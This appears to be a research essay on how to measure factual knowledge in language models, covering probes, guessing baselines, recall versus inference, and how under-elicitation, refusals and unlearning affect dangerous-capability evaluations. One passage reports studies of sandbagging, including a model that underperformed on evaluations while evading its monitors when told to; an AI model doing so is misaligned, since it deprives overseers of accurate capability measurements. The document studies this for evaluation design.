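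The probe could still have learned cues that tend to accompany correct answers, such as whether the model is familiar with the subject, which does not indicate which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this by training the probe on questions that the model answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They did not test whether this worked better than the alternatives.

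The probe might also have learned to prefer names that look normal, because the right answers in its training were the model's most probable ones, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces stranger text. This preference could make it rank the reference answers, which are real names from a database, higher than it otherwise would against 1,000 samples that may include garbled names. A good control would be to add someone else's real spouse to the candidates and see how often the probe ranks that person first.

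Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that much of the knowledge that looks hidden in a model may be visible in its output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, which would usually count as strong evidence of hidden knowledge. But the model's own preference for "yes" over "no" was also stronger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. The model was so biased towards "yes" that this difference never affected its answers.

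Correcting the bias with a single number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's remaining advantage over the output probabilities was under one percentage point. Letting the smallest model reason before answering raised its accuracy to 90%, about what the probe achieved from the model's internal states without reasoning.

This kind of bias can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. $K$ compares answers to the same question, so a general tendency to say "correct" would raise all their scores without changing their order. In addition, Villuri and colleagues studied logic rather than recall, using prompts that supply everything the model needs.

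In a more relevant control, their probe saw only the conclusion, without the premises, and still ranked 82% of pairs correctly, so the text of a conclusion was often enough to identify it as false. In another, models wrote their own conclusions, and a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, matched or beat the probes. *Inside-Out* compared its probe with scores from the same model, but not with a classifier that uses only the text.

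Another check is to train the probe on a different model's internal states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own states, and separately those of other models, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. On factual tests, the models got the same questions right or wrong about 80% of the time. For two of the three models, another model's states predicted success about as well as the model's own. On questions where the models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Probes that predict success therefore seem to detect mostly how hard a question is, and only a little about what the particular model can recall.

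These probes predicted success from the question alone, which is easier to do without knowing the fact than ranking answers is. But the same control would work for *Inside-Out*. If Llama's states ranked Gemma's candidates as well as Gemma's own states did, the probe's success would not be evidence about Gemma in particular.

Some probes gain more from their training than others. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes consistently beat models' own answers, but it trained a separate probe for each dataset. Such a probe can learn regularities in how that dataset's questions and options fit together.

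Any of these results would be easier to interpret if researchers knew which facts the model had learned. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that studies of models' answers and internal states rarely check what was in the models' training data. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing the training data. Their classifiers did much better on models trained on varied biographies. All the classifiers had the same kind of training, so the difference must have come from the models.

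### When guessing passes the test

Generous criteria can count guesses as knowledge. A model that guesses among 20 equally likely professions is right 5% of the time, so it has a 99.4% chance ($1 - 0.95^{100}$) of being right at least once in 100 independent tries. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the chance falls to about 10%, and with 10,000 to about 1%. Testing with a high $k$ therefore requires either questions with many plausible answers or a baseline that shows how often guessing would succeed.

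Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, built such a baseline by listing the $k$ most common answers in a dataset's training questions, without looking at the test question. They then calculated how much of the remaining room for improvement the model achieved:

$$\text{normalised coverage} = \frac{\text{model's pass@}k - \text{baseline's pass@}k}{1 - \text{baseline's pass@}k}$$

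On MATH, the baseline solved 73% of the problems with 1,000 guesses. Llama 3 70B solved 97%, which gives a normalised coverage of about 0.89. All the older Pythia models did worse than the baseline, although their raw scores also rose steadily with more tries. The team inspected ten correct answers from the largest Pythia model and found wrong reasoning in nine.

They also tested EntityQuestions, where the list of common answers beat the models at large enough $k$. Their sample covered all types of question, including some with few possible answers. *Inside-Out* and *Thinking to Recall* used only the four types described above, partly because the answers to those are hard to guess. That is convincing for questions about spouses, but less so for record labels and manufacturers, since a few large companies account for many of the answers. A separate baseline for each type would show how much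 this matters.

The list is a demanding baseline in one way, because it never repeats an answer and a model often does. But a model can beat it too easily by using the question to make a better guess, such as a Norwegian name for the husband of a Norwegian skier. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a question about which land mammal has the longest tail. The giraffe is not a common answer in the training questions, but a model would soon reach it by listing land mammals.

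Under a still more generous criterion, a model knows a fact if the answer is among its $k$ most probable tokens. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that Llama 3 8B's score on a set of general facts rose from 17.2% at $k = 1$ to 57.9% at $k = 5$. They conclude that models store much more than they express.

However, Tao and colleagues counted a match if any of the tokens shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so the token "her" would match Christopher Nolan. At $k = 100$, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 68% on popular books, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 44%. They interpret such results as showing that larger models don't necessarily remember more, but the measure could partly reflect something other than memory. Scoring the same tokens against the answer to a different question would give a suitable baseline.

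### Stored answers and inferred ones

If a model usually answers correctly after writing a trace, its success isn't just luck, but it may have inferred the answer rather than recalled it. For example, it might infer from Oasis's Manchester origins that the band first played at the Boardwalk, which is the same answer it would give if it had stored the fact.

Someone who only wants to know where Oasis played can ignore whether the model recalled or inferred the answer, as long as it is right. The difference matters more when they don't know whether to trust the answer. An inference from what is typical will be wrong for a band that started somewhere unusual, and the model may sound just as sure. But a reader can check the steps of an inference, while a recalled fact comes with no evidence.

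On some philosophical accounts, the inferred answer is therefore better evidence that the model knows the fact. Fierro and colleagues apply five definitions of knowledge to language models, including one on which a true belief must also have a justification. When they asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses, it answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model did not know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires all its beliefs to be consistent, but it did under the one that requires justification, because it could give a correct step-by-step explanation.

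Many traces that help a model recall a fact do not justify its answer. Repeating "Let me think." or listing a country's other cities before naming its capital gives no reason to believe the answer. A trace can thus show that a model has access to a fact without giving a reader grounds for believing it.

The distinction is essential for research on how models work. A developer might add training data if the model lacks a fact, but change how the model learns to answer if it has the fact but fails to recall it. Inferred answers would also distort estimates of a model's size based on the number of facts it can recall.

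Whether a model remembers harmful information or works it out matters a great deal to a developer trying to remove that information, even though it matters little to someone who obtains it. Leaving a document out of the training data may keep a model from storing a fact, but the model may still be able to infer it from other facts. A fact that is stored but hard to recall may also come out later under a different prompt, which Gekhman and colleagues mention as a risk of hidden knowledge.

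### Stating the procedure and the budget

Researchers can avoid the dispute over the word "know" by saying how the model had to answer and how many tries it had. For *The Lantern Tax*, they could report that the model names the author in 3% of direct answers and 70% of answers after a trace. Anyone can check these claims, and they don't contradict each other. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly defines a model's capabilities as performance significantly above a baseline over a stated range of questions and prompts.

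Naming the method used to test recall also keeps a claim true if someone later finds a better method. Ma and Hewitt improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall slightly with a different prompt and much more with further training. Saying that the original model did not know the facts it failed to recall would have been wrong for many of them, but it would still be true that the model did not recall them with its default prompt.

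The main objection to reporting only success rates is that they describe behaviour, while people who ask what a model knows usually want to know about the model itself, whose weights stay the same when the prompt changes. If a model gives a fact after writing intermediate text, completes a passage with it and picks it out of four options, the simplest explanation is usually that the model has stored the fact, and a list of success rates omits this explanation.

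Philosophers have had a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) discusses a simple analysis, stated by David Lewis, on which a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it. The analysis fails when something other than the disposition produces the response. In one of Lewis's examples, a person who hates styrofoam destroys any styrofoam cup that someone strikes, although the cup isn't fragile.

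Knowing a fact resembles a disposition to give the right answer. A claim about a disposition is vague until someone specifies the stimulus, so a claim that a model knows a fact should name the procedure used to elicit the answer. Tests of knowledge, like tests of dispositions, can also be passed for the wrong reason. The researcher therefore has to rule out other sources of the right answer, such as a lucky guess or a prompt that contains it.

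The claim that a model knows a fact would be empty if we allowed any procedure for drawing the fact out, because training can teach a model almost any fact. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This distinction doesn't fit factual recall very well. Yang and colleagues trained models on some questions and improved their answers to questions about facts that the training did not contain. A better rule is that the procedure may change how the model answers, but must not supply the fact or enough information to infer it.

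It makes sense to report the procedure, the number of tries and the chance baseline, and to say that a model has stored a fact only when several procedures support that claim. One procedure that reliably beats chance without supplying the answer is enough to show that a model can produce a fact. A failure shows only that the model did not produce the fact under the conditions tested. In *Inside-Out*, for example, even 1,000 direct tries missed some answers that a probe ranked first.

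## What this means for dangerous-capability evaluations

AI developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of industry practice, gives examples such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks or developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some tests are sets of questions about dangerous subjects. The developer compares the model's score with a threshold, often the score of human experts, and a model that scores below it usually needs fewer safeguards.

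Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that shows less than it can do. Requiring direct answers to factual questions can under-elicit a model, because it may have stored facts that it gives only after writing intermediate text. A model can also score too low because it refuses to answer or runs out of tokens while reasoning.

### Why low scores need more care than high ones

A model rarely gets a high score by accident, so a high score shows that it has the knowledge, even if a better test would raise it. A low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the test failed to bring it out. After a low score, developers often have to assume that the knowledge is missing. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute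 much to severe harm.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats a low score on multiple-choice questions as only an indirect sign that a model is less likely to help someone cause harm. It describes the knowledge in such questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. If that is right, a high score proves little about real danger, but a low score could largely rule it out, provided evaluators can trust that low score.

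Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sets a threshold of 60% on a test of open-ended factual questions, and a model scores 55% when it answers directly. The model has also encoded the answers to another 30% of the questions but fails to recall them. If it recalls half of these when it writes a reasoning trace, its score rises to 70%. The developer would have declared the model safe based on the direct score, even though it scores 10 points above the threshold when users turn reasoning on.

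Let $D$ be the score with direct answers, $E$ the share of questions whose answers are encoded but not recalled, $r$ the fraction of these that a trace recovers, and $L$ the share of questions where a trace turns a right answer into a wrong one. Ignoring any answers the model works out from other facts, the score with reasoning on is

$$S = D + rE - L$$

If traces never turn a correct answer wrong, the model reaches 60% by recovering a sixth of the encoded answers. If they turn 5% of all answers from right to wrong, it has to recover a third. Reasoning models recovered 40–65% of such facts on WikiProfile, so both recovery rates are plausible for facts from Wikipedia. The result depends more on $E$, which could be much smaller for specialist information. If the model had encoded only another 8% of the answers, recovering half of them would bring it to 59%, and the developer's verdict would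 not change.

### How hazardous-knowledge tests are scored

Developers often use three public tests. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that has harmless and harmful uses. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers problems in laboratory work with viruses. LAB-Bench covers biology research more generally and includes question sets on troubleshooting published protocols (ProtocolQA), reading figures (FigQA) and planning genetic cloning (CloningScenarios).

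The table shows the scores in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which the company measured before adding safeguards.

| Test | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 91% | 61% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 90% | 43% |
| VCT | 54% | 22% |
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 79% |
| FigQA | 66% | 77% |
| CloningScenarios | 67% | 60% |

According to the card's text, Grok is below the human baseline on CloningScenarios, but the scores put it above. xAI notes that these baselines probably underestimate experts with experience in a question's particular subject.

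Turning reasoning off should lower scores less on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP than on open-ended questions, because models can often recognise a fact among four options when they can't produce it. The options provide some of the help that a reasoning trace would otherwise give. But a good multiple-choice score can overstate what a user would get from the model, because a user who asks for a fact doesn't supply four options.

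OpenAI avoids this problem by rewriting 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 41% on this version. The gap between this score and Grok's 79% doesn't measure the effect of the format, because the models differ, but OpenAI describes the open-ended version as harder and more realistic.

The VCT has unusually strict scoring. In the version OpenAI uses, each of the 322 questions comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. A model can therefore know a lot and still score low. If it judges each statement correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets 38% of six-statement questions right. At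 90% per statement, it gets 53%. A modest improvement in recall could thus raise the score a lot.

Two scores on the VCT may also cover different questions. Of the full benchmark's 279 questions, 172 require images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves those out. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107, close to their 22.1% overall, but a model that reads images poorly might do much better on the text-only questions than on the full benchmark.

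### What developers report about their methods

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists details for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but "Not Mentioned" for those from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These five companies may have tested their models carefully, but without published details, outsiders can't tell what a low score means.

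Anthropic reported using extended thinking in its CBRN tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with tools, prompts it had improved after studying failures, and versions of the model that did not refuse requests. OpenAI listed similar methods for GPT-5 but did not say which ones it used in which tests. Google DeepMind reported using prompt engineering in its CBRN tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 to 50 attempts per task in its cybersecurity tests.

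Repeated attempts appear mostly in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had also counted a hacking challenge as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeded. One exception is Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, for which it reported the best of five attempts. Counting a single success makes sense for hacking because an attacker can see whether an attack worked and ignore the failures. Someone who asks for a fact usually can't tell which of 12 different answers is right, so average accuracy better measures what that person gains.

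Newer system cards give more detail about some of these choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, says the company recently updated its version of the VCT to support thinking and effort settings. Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 56% on the old version to 59% on the new one, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. If the old version restricted reasoning, the results suggest that the restriction had little effect on VCT scores.

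Google asked Gemini 3 Pro each multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the options in a different order each time, and reported the overall share of correct answers. This reduces the noise from sampling and from any preference for, say, the first option. But the overall share doesn't show how the correct answers are spread across questions, so developers should also publish how often the model got each question right.

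Developers don't always test the exact model they release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version. For Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic took several scores from an earlier snapshot because that was the version it had without refusals. Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and then checked the final version for changes. An earlier snapshot may recall slightly less than the final model, so testing one to avoid refusals can still underestimate what the final model can recall.

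### Refusals as a separate cause of low scores

If a test on a dangerous subject marks refusals as wrong, a model can fail questions it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for Astra on its tests of laboratory knowledge, one counting all refusals as failures and the other counting them all as successes. It compares the scores with thresholds based on expert performance.

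| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra passes the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. It got 86% of the other 44 questions right. If it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, its true score would be 86%, above the threshold.

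Astra might be able to score higher than its adjusted 45.4% on ProtocolQA. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound on performance, but that holds only for errors caused by refusals. A wrong answer still counts as wrong, even if a longer trace or more training might have corrected it. OpenAI acknowledges this in the same card, describing its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs.

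Evaluators can avoid refusals by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version without safety training. Anthropic found that its helpful-only model still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it does not think this affected its conclusions.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later. The Commission published a Code of Practice that helps developers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary and calls its Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

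According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and minimise under-elicitation. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and how people will normally use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and adapting test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering, including any trace.

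A knowledge test that allowed only direct answers would be hard to reconcile with these requirements if the released model normally reasons. Anyone can turn on a reasoning mode, so an evaluator who leaves it off elicits less from the model than even an unskilled misuser could. But the summary doesn't give a minimum reasoning budget or number of samples, so two developers could follow the Code and still get quite different scores from the same model.

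Developers' own frameworks are similarly general. Google aims to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations (scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps). It also recognises that others may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it does, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that commits the developer to fine-tuning and prompt optimisation, with effort that reflects the resources of people who might misuse the model. The review scores that framework 75% for justifying its elicitation methods and asks for specifics, such as how much computation the developer uses for fine-tuning. Without such figures, outsiders can't check whether the developer's effort matches what a misuser could do.

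### How much fine-tuning can recover

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need a model with a known ability that ordinary tests miss. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, so they looked incapable without it. The paper then tested whether further training could restore those abilities without the password.

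A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, even when they all came from a restricted part of the subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. The result for restricted demonstrations is especially relevant to factual knowledge, because if training on some topics restores answers about others, the training can't have supplied those answers.

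Fine-tuning may not reveal every hidden ability this easily. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform, warns that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. This matters more now that models are better at hiding what they do. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of such behaviour in Mythos 5.1.

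A recall failure differs from both cases because the model isn't withholding anything. The closest evidence is that reinforcement learning on one set of trivia questions improved small models' direct answers about facts the training did not cover. Small changes to the prompt helped much less. So an evaluator who tries a few prompts without success has learned little about what the model stores.

### Where recall failures could change a verdict

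Most published scores for the leading developers' newest models probably already include the effect of a trace on recall. These models normally reason before they answer, and Anthropic reports using extended thinking in its tests. Better recall would also rarely change the outcome, because the models already exceed most of the knowledge thresholds. OpenAI treats Astra as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic applies the matching safeguards to Mythos 5.1 as a precaution.

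These companies do claim that their models lack more advanced abilities, such as helping experts develop new kinds of threats, but they base those claims on different evidence. In OpenAI's four current tests for its higher, Critical level, the model has to predict the results of biological experiments, which come mostly from unpublished data. OpenAI also ran three of these tests on a helpful-only version of the model, which stayed below the threshold too. A model can't recall unpublished results, so recall failures can explain little of these low scores.

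The same applies to some of the questions about laboratory work. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures unavailable online, and chose the tacit knowledge questions to be obscure to people without direct experience. A model is less likely to have stored the answers to these questions than facts from Wikipedia. If reasoning raises its score, the model probably worked out more of the answers rather than recalling them. WMDP depends more on general knowledge, but Grok 4.20 already gets about 90% of its biology and chemistry questions right, which leaves little room for improvement.

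None of the studies that measured recall with and without a trace used hazardous facts. It is hard to predict how such facts would differ, because rare facts are harder to recall but also less likely to be stored. Researchers could study this with harmless facts of similar rarity, such as details from specialist papers on ordinary laboratory techniques.

Being able to recall a fact also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. External testers told Google that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, but helped people with less training very little and sometimes hindered them. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found that some of its figures were guesses, and that users without the relevant expertise tended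 not to catch its errors. A trace may help a model produce more correct facts, but novices may still be unable to tell them from false ones.

To find out what models add in practice, Google also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with either a language model or internet access only. Such a trial costs much more than a set of questions, so developers can't run one for every model.

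Recall failures are more likely to matter for models near a threshold, which could be smaller models or models from developers that publish nothing about elicitation. Recall failures could also affect tests that demand an immediate answer because this is cheaper or easier to grade. They may matter most when a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, because that claim depends entirely on a low score.

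### Removed knowledge and knowledge that is hard to reach

Developers can try to keep dangerous facts out of a model by filtering documents about the subject out of the training data, or by training the finished model to lose the knowledge, which is called unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses filtering to try to make open-weight models safer even if someone tampers with them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so its developer can't rely on refusals or on monitoring how people use it.

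If filtering removes every training document that contains a fact, and the fact doesn't follow from other facts, a trace can't bring it out. But a filter may miss some documents, and models tend to store facts that appear in only a few documents without being able to recall them directly. An imperfect filter could therefore leave the model able to recall some facts only after a trace, when it would otherwise have recalled them easily. Testing with direct answers would then exaggerate how well the filter had worked.

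Unlearning further trains a model that already has the facts. This training might erase them from the weights, or it might only make them harder to recall when the model is asked directly. WMDP's full title presents it as a benchmark for measuring and reducing malicious use with unlearning, so low scores on it are a natural measure of success. But either outcome would lower the score on direct questions, so the score alone can't show whether the facts are still stored.

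In another invented example, two models both score 26% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. The developer filtered the first model's training data and used unlearning on the second. An evaluator then fine-tunes both on harmless questions in the same format that share no facts with the test. The first model still scores 26%, while the second rises to 45%. The fine-tuning didn't supply any answers, so the second model must have kept much of the knowledge, which its original score didn't show.

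A chance-level multiple-choice score is still better evidence of removal than a low score on open-ended questions, because the model only has to recognise the answer among the options. A score well below chance would be suspicious. On 60 questions with four options each, guessing produces about 15 correct answers on average, and the probability of getting fewer than 7 is below 1%. A model that gets only 4 right is probably avoiding the correct answers, which it can do only if it has some information about them.

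An easy first step is to compare the model's scores with reasoning on and off. If the score is higher with reasoning on, direct answers understated what the model can produce. But this doesn't prove that the removed facts are still stored, because the model may have inferred the answers from facts the developer left in. The developer needs to know which happened. Better unlearning would help if the facts are still stored. If the model inferred the answers, the developer would have to remove more of the surrounding knowledge, which would probably also make the model less useful for legitimate work.

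The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* contains a prompt for turning a dense scientific document into a multiple-choice exam on technical knowledge likely to be unique to that document. Such questions would suit a test of whether filtering removed knowledge from a model, since the model is less likely to answer them correctly from general background knowledge. The developer could generate questions from a set of documents it filtered out and a similar set it kept. If the model did no better than chance on the first set but well on the second, a general weakness at such questions could not explain its low score on the first.

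Even completely removing information from a model's weights only prevents the model from recalling it. The model may still find the information if it can search the web, and it can use information from a document in its prompt. Developers should test a removal claim with and without tools and report the results separately.

### Designing a test for missing knowledge

A test meant to show that a model lacks certain knowledge should compare several conditions, using the same questions in each.

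| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Direct answers and answers after a normal trace | Knowledge the model produces only after writing |
| Normal and longer reasoning budgets | Whether the normal budget stops too early |
| The standard model and a helpful-only version | Answers lost to refusals |
| The model before and after fine-tuning on harmless questions with no facts in common with the test | Knowledge that ordinary prompts fail to bring out |
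| No tools and web search | What the user can find beyond the model's weights |

Evaluators should change one thing at a time. Agarwal (2026) compared two ways of running Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that safety test results shifted materially. One setup had reasoning on and ran on the developer's own servers with a content filter. The other had reasoning off and ran on another company's servers without that filter. The comparison shows that a single score is unreliable, but it can't show how much of the shift came from reasoning.

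Evaluators can set the reasoning budget by doubling the limit until the score stops rising, and should also try the model's highest effort setting. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that stopped at the middle setting would have missed most of the benefit of reasoning. The results should include the share of traces that hit the limit, since an unfinished trace is weak evidence of what the model could recall.

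The number of answers per question determines how confidently an evaluator can say that the model never gives a particular fact. If none of $n$ independent answers is right, the model's chance of success per try is, with 95% confidence, below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well when $n$ is large. One hundred wrong answers put the chance below 3%, but eight only put it below 31%. Sampling settings should be the same in every condition if the developer's software allows it.

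More answers per question can't make up for having too few questions. Suppose the test has 200 questions, which stand for a much larger field of knowledge, and the model scores 55%. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about

$$0.55 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.61$$

so this result would not rule out a true score of 60% even if the test had brought out everything the model knows. With 1,000 questions, the upper end would be just under 58%.

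Every format also needs its own baseline for guessing. For questions with one correct option, the baseline is one divided by the number of options. For open-ended questions, the evaluator can check how often guesses from a list of common answers would be correct. Testing a model on the options without the question is also useful, because badly written options can give away the answer. If the model scores 40% this way with four options, then a score of 40%, rather than 25%, indicates no knowledge of the subject.

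Along with the scores, a developer should publish which version of the model it tested, the reasoning setting and budget, the number of answers per question, and the share of questions the model declined to answer. It should also report how many answers the reasoning trace changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If the threshold is the score of human experts who had internet access and several hours, the developer should say so next to that score.

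Evaluators still need to find out whether the full set of test conditions would detect knowledge that a model has but struggles to recall. They can test this by fine-tuning a model on harmless invented facts, each in only one or two wordings so that direct questions often fail, and counting how many it recalls under those conditions. The result would be only a rough guide, because fine-tuning is an unusual way for a model to learn. Testing recall of harmless facts that the developer knows were in the original training data would be a useful second check.

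Suppose that before the test there is a probability $p$ that the model has enough knowledge to pass the threshold, and that the test would detect this with probability $s$. If a model without the knowledge never passes, the probability that a model has it despite a low score is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If a model is as likely as not to have a piece of dangerous knowledge, a low score on a test that detects such knowledge 60% of the time still leaves a 29% chance that the model has it. With a test that detects it 95% of the time, the chance is about 5%. For facts that are hard to recall, a test limited to direct answers could easily be closer to the 60% test than to the 95% one.

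If the model scores low under all these conditions, the developer can reasonably state that it did not reach the threshold with the budgets, tools and training used, and report the estimated chance that the test missed knowledge the model has. If that chance is small enough for the harm at stake, the developer can treat the knowledge as absent when deciding whether to release the model. The developer would need to test again after raising the reasoning budget, since more reasoning could bring out more of what the same weights contain.
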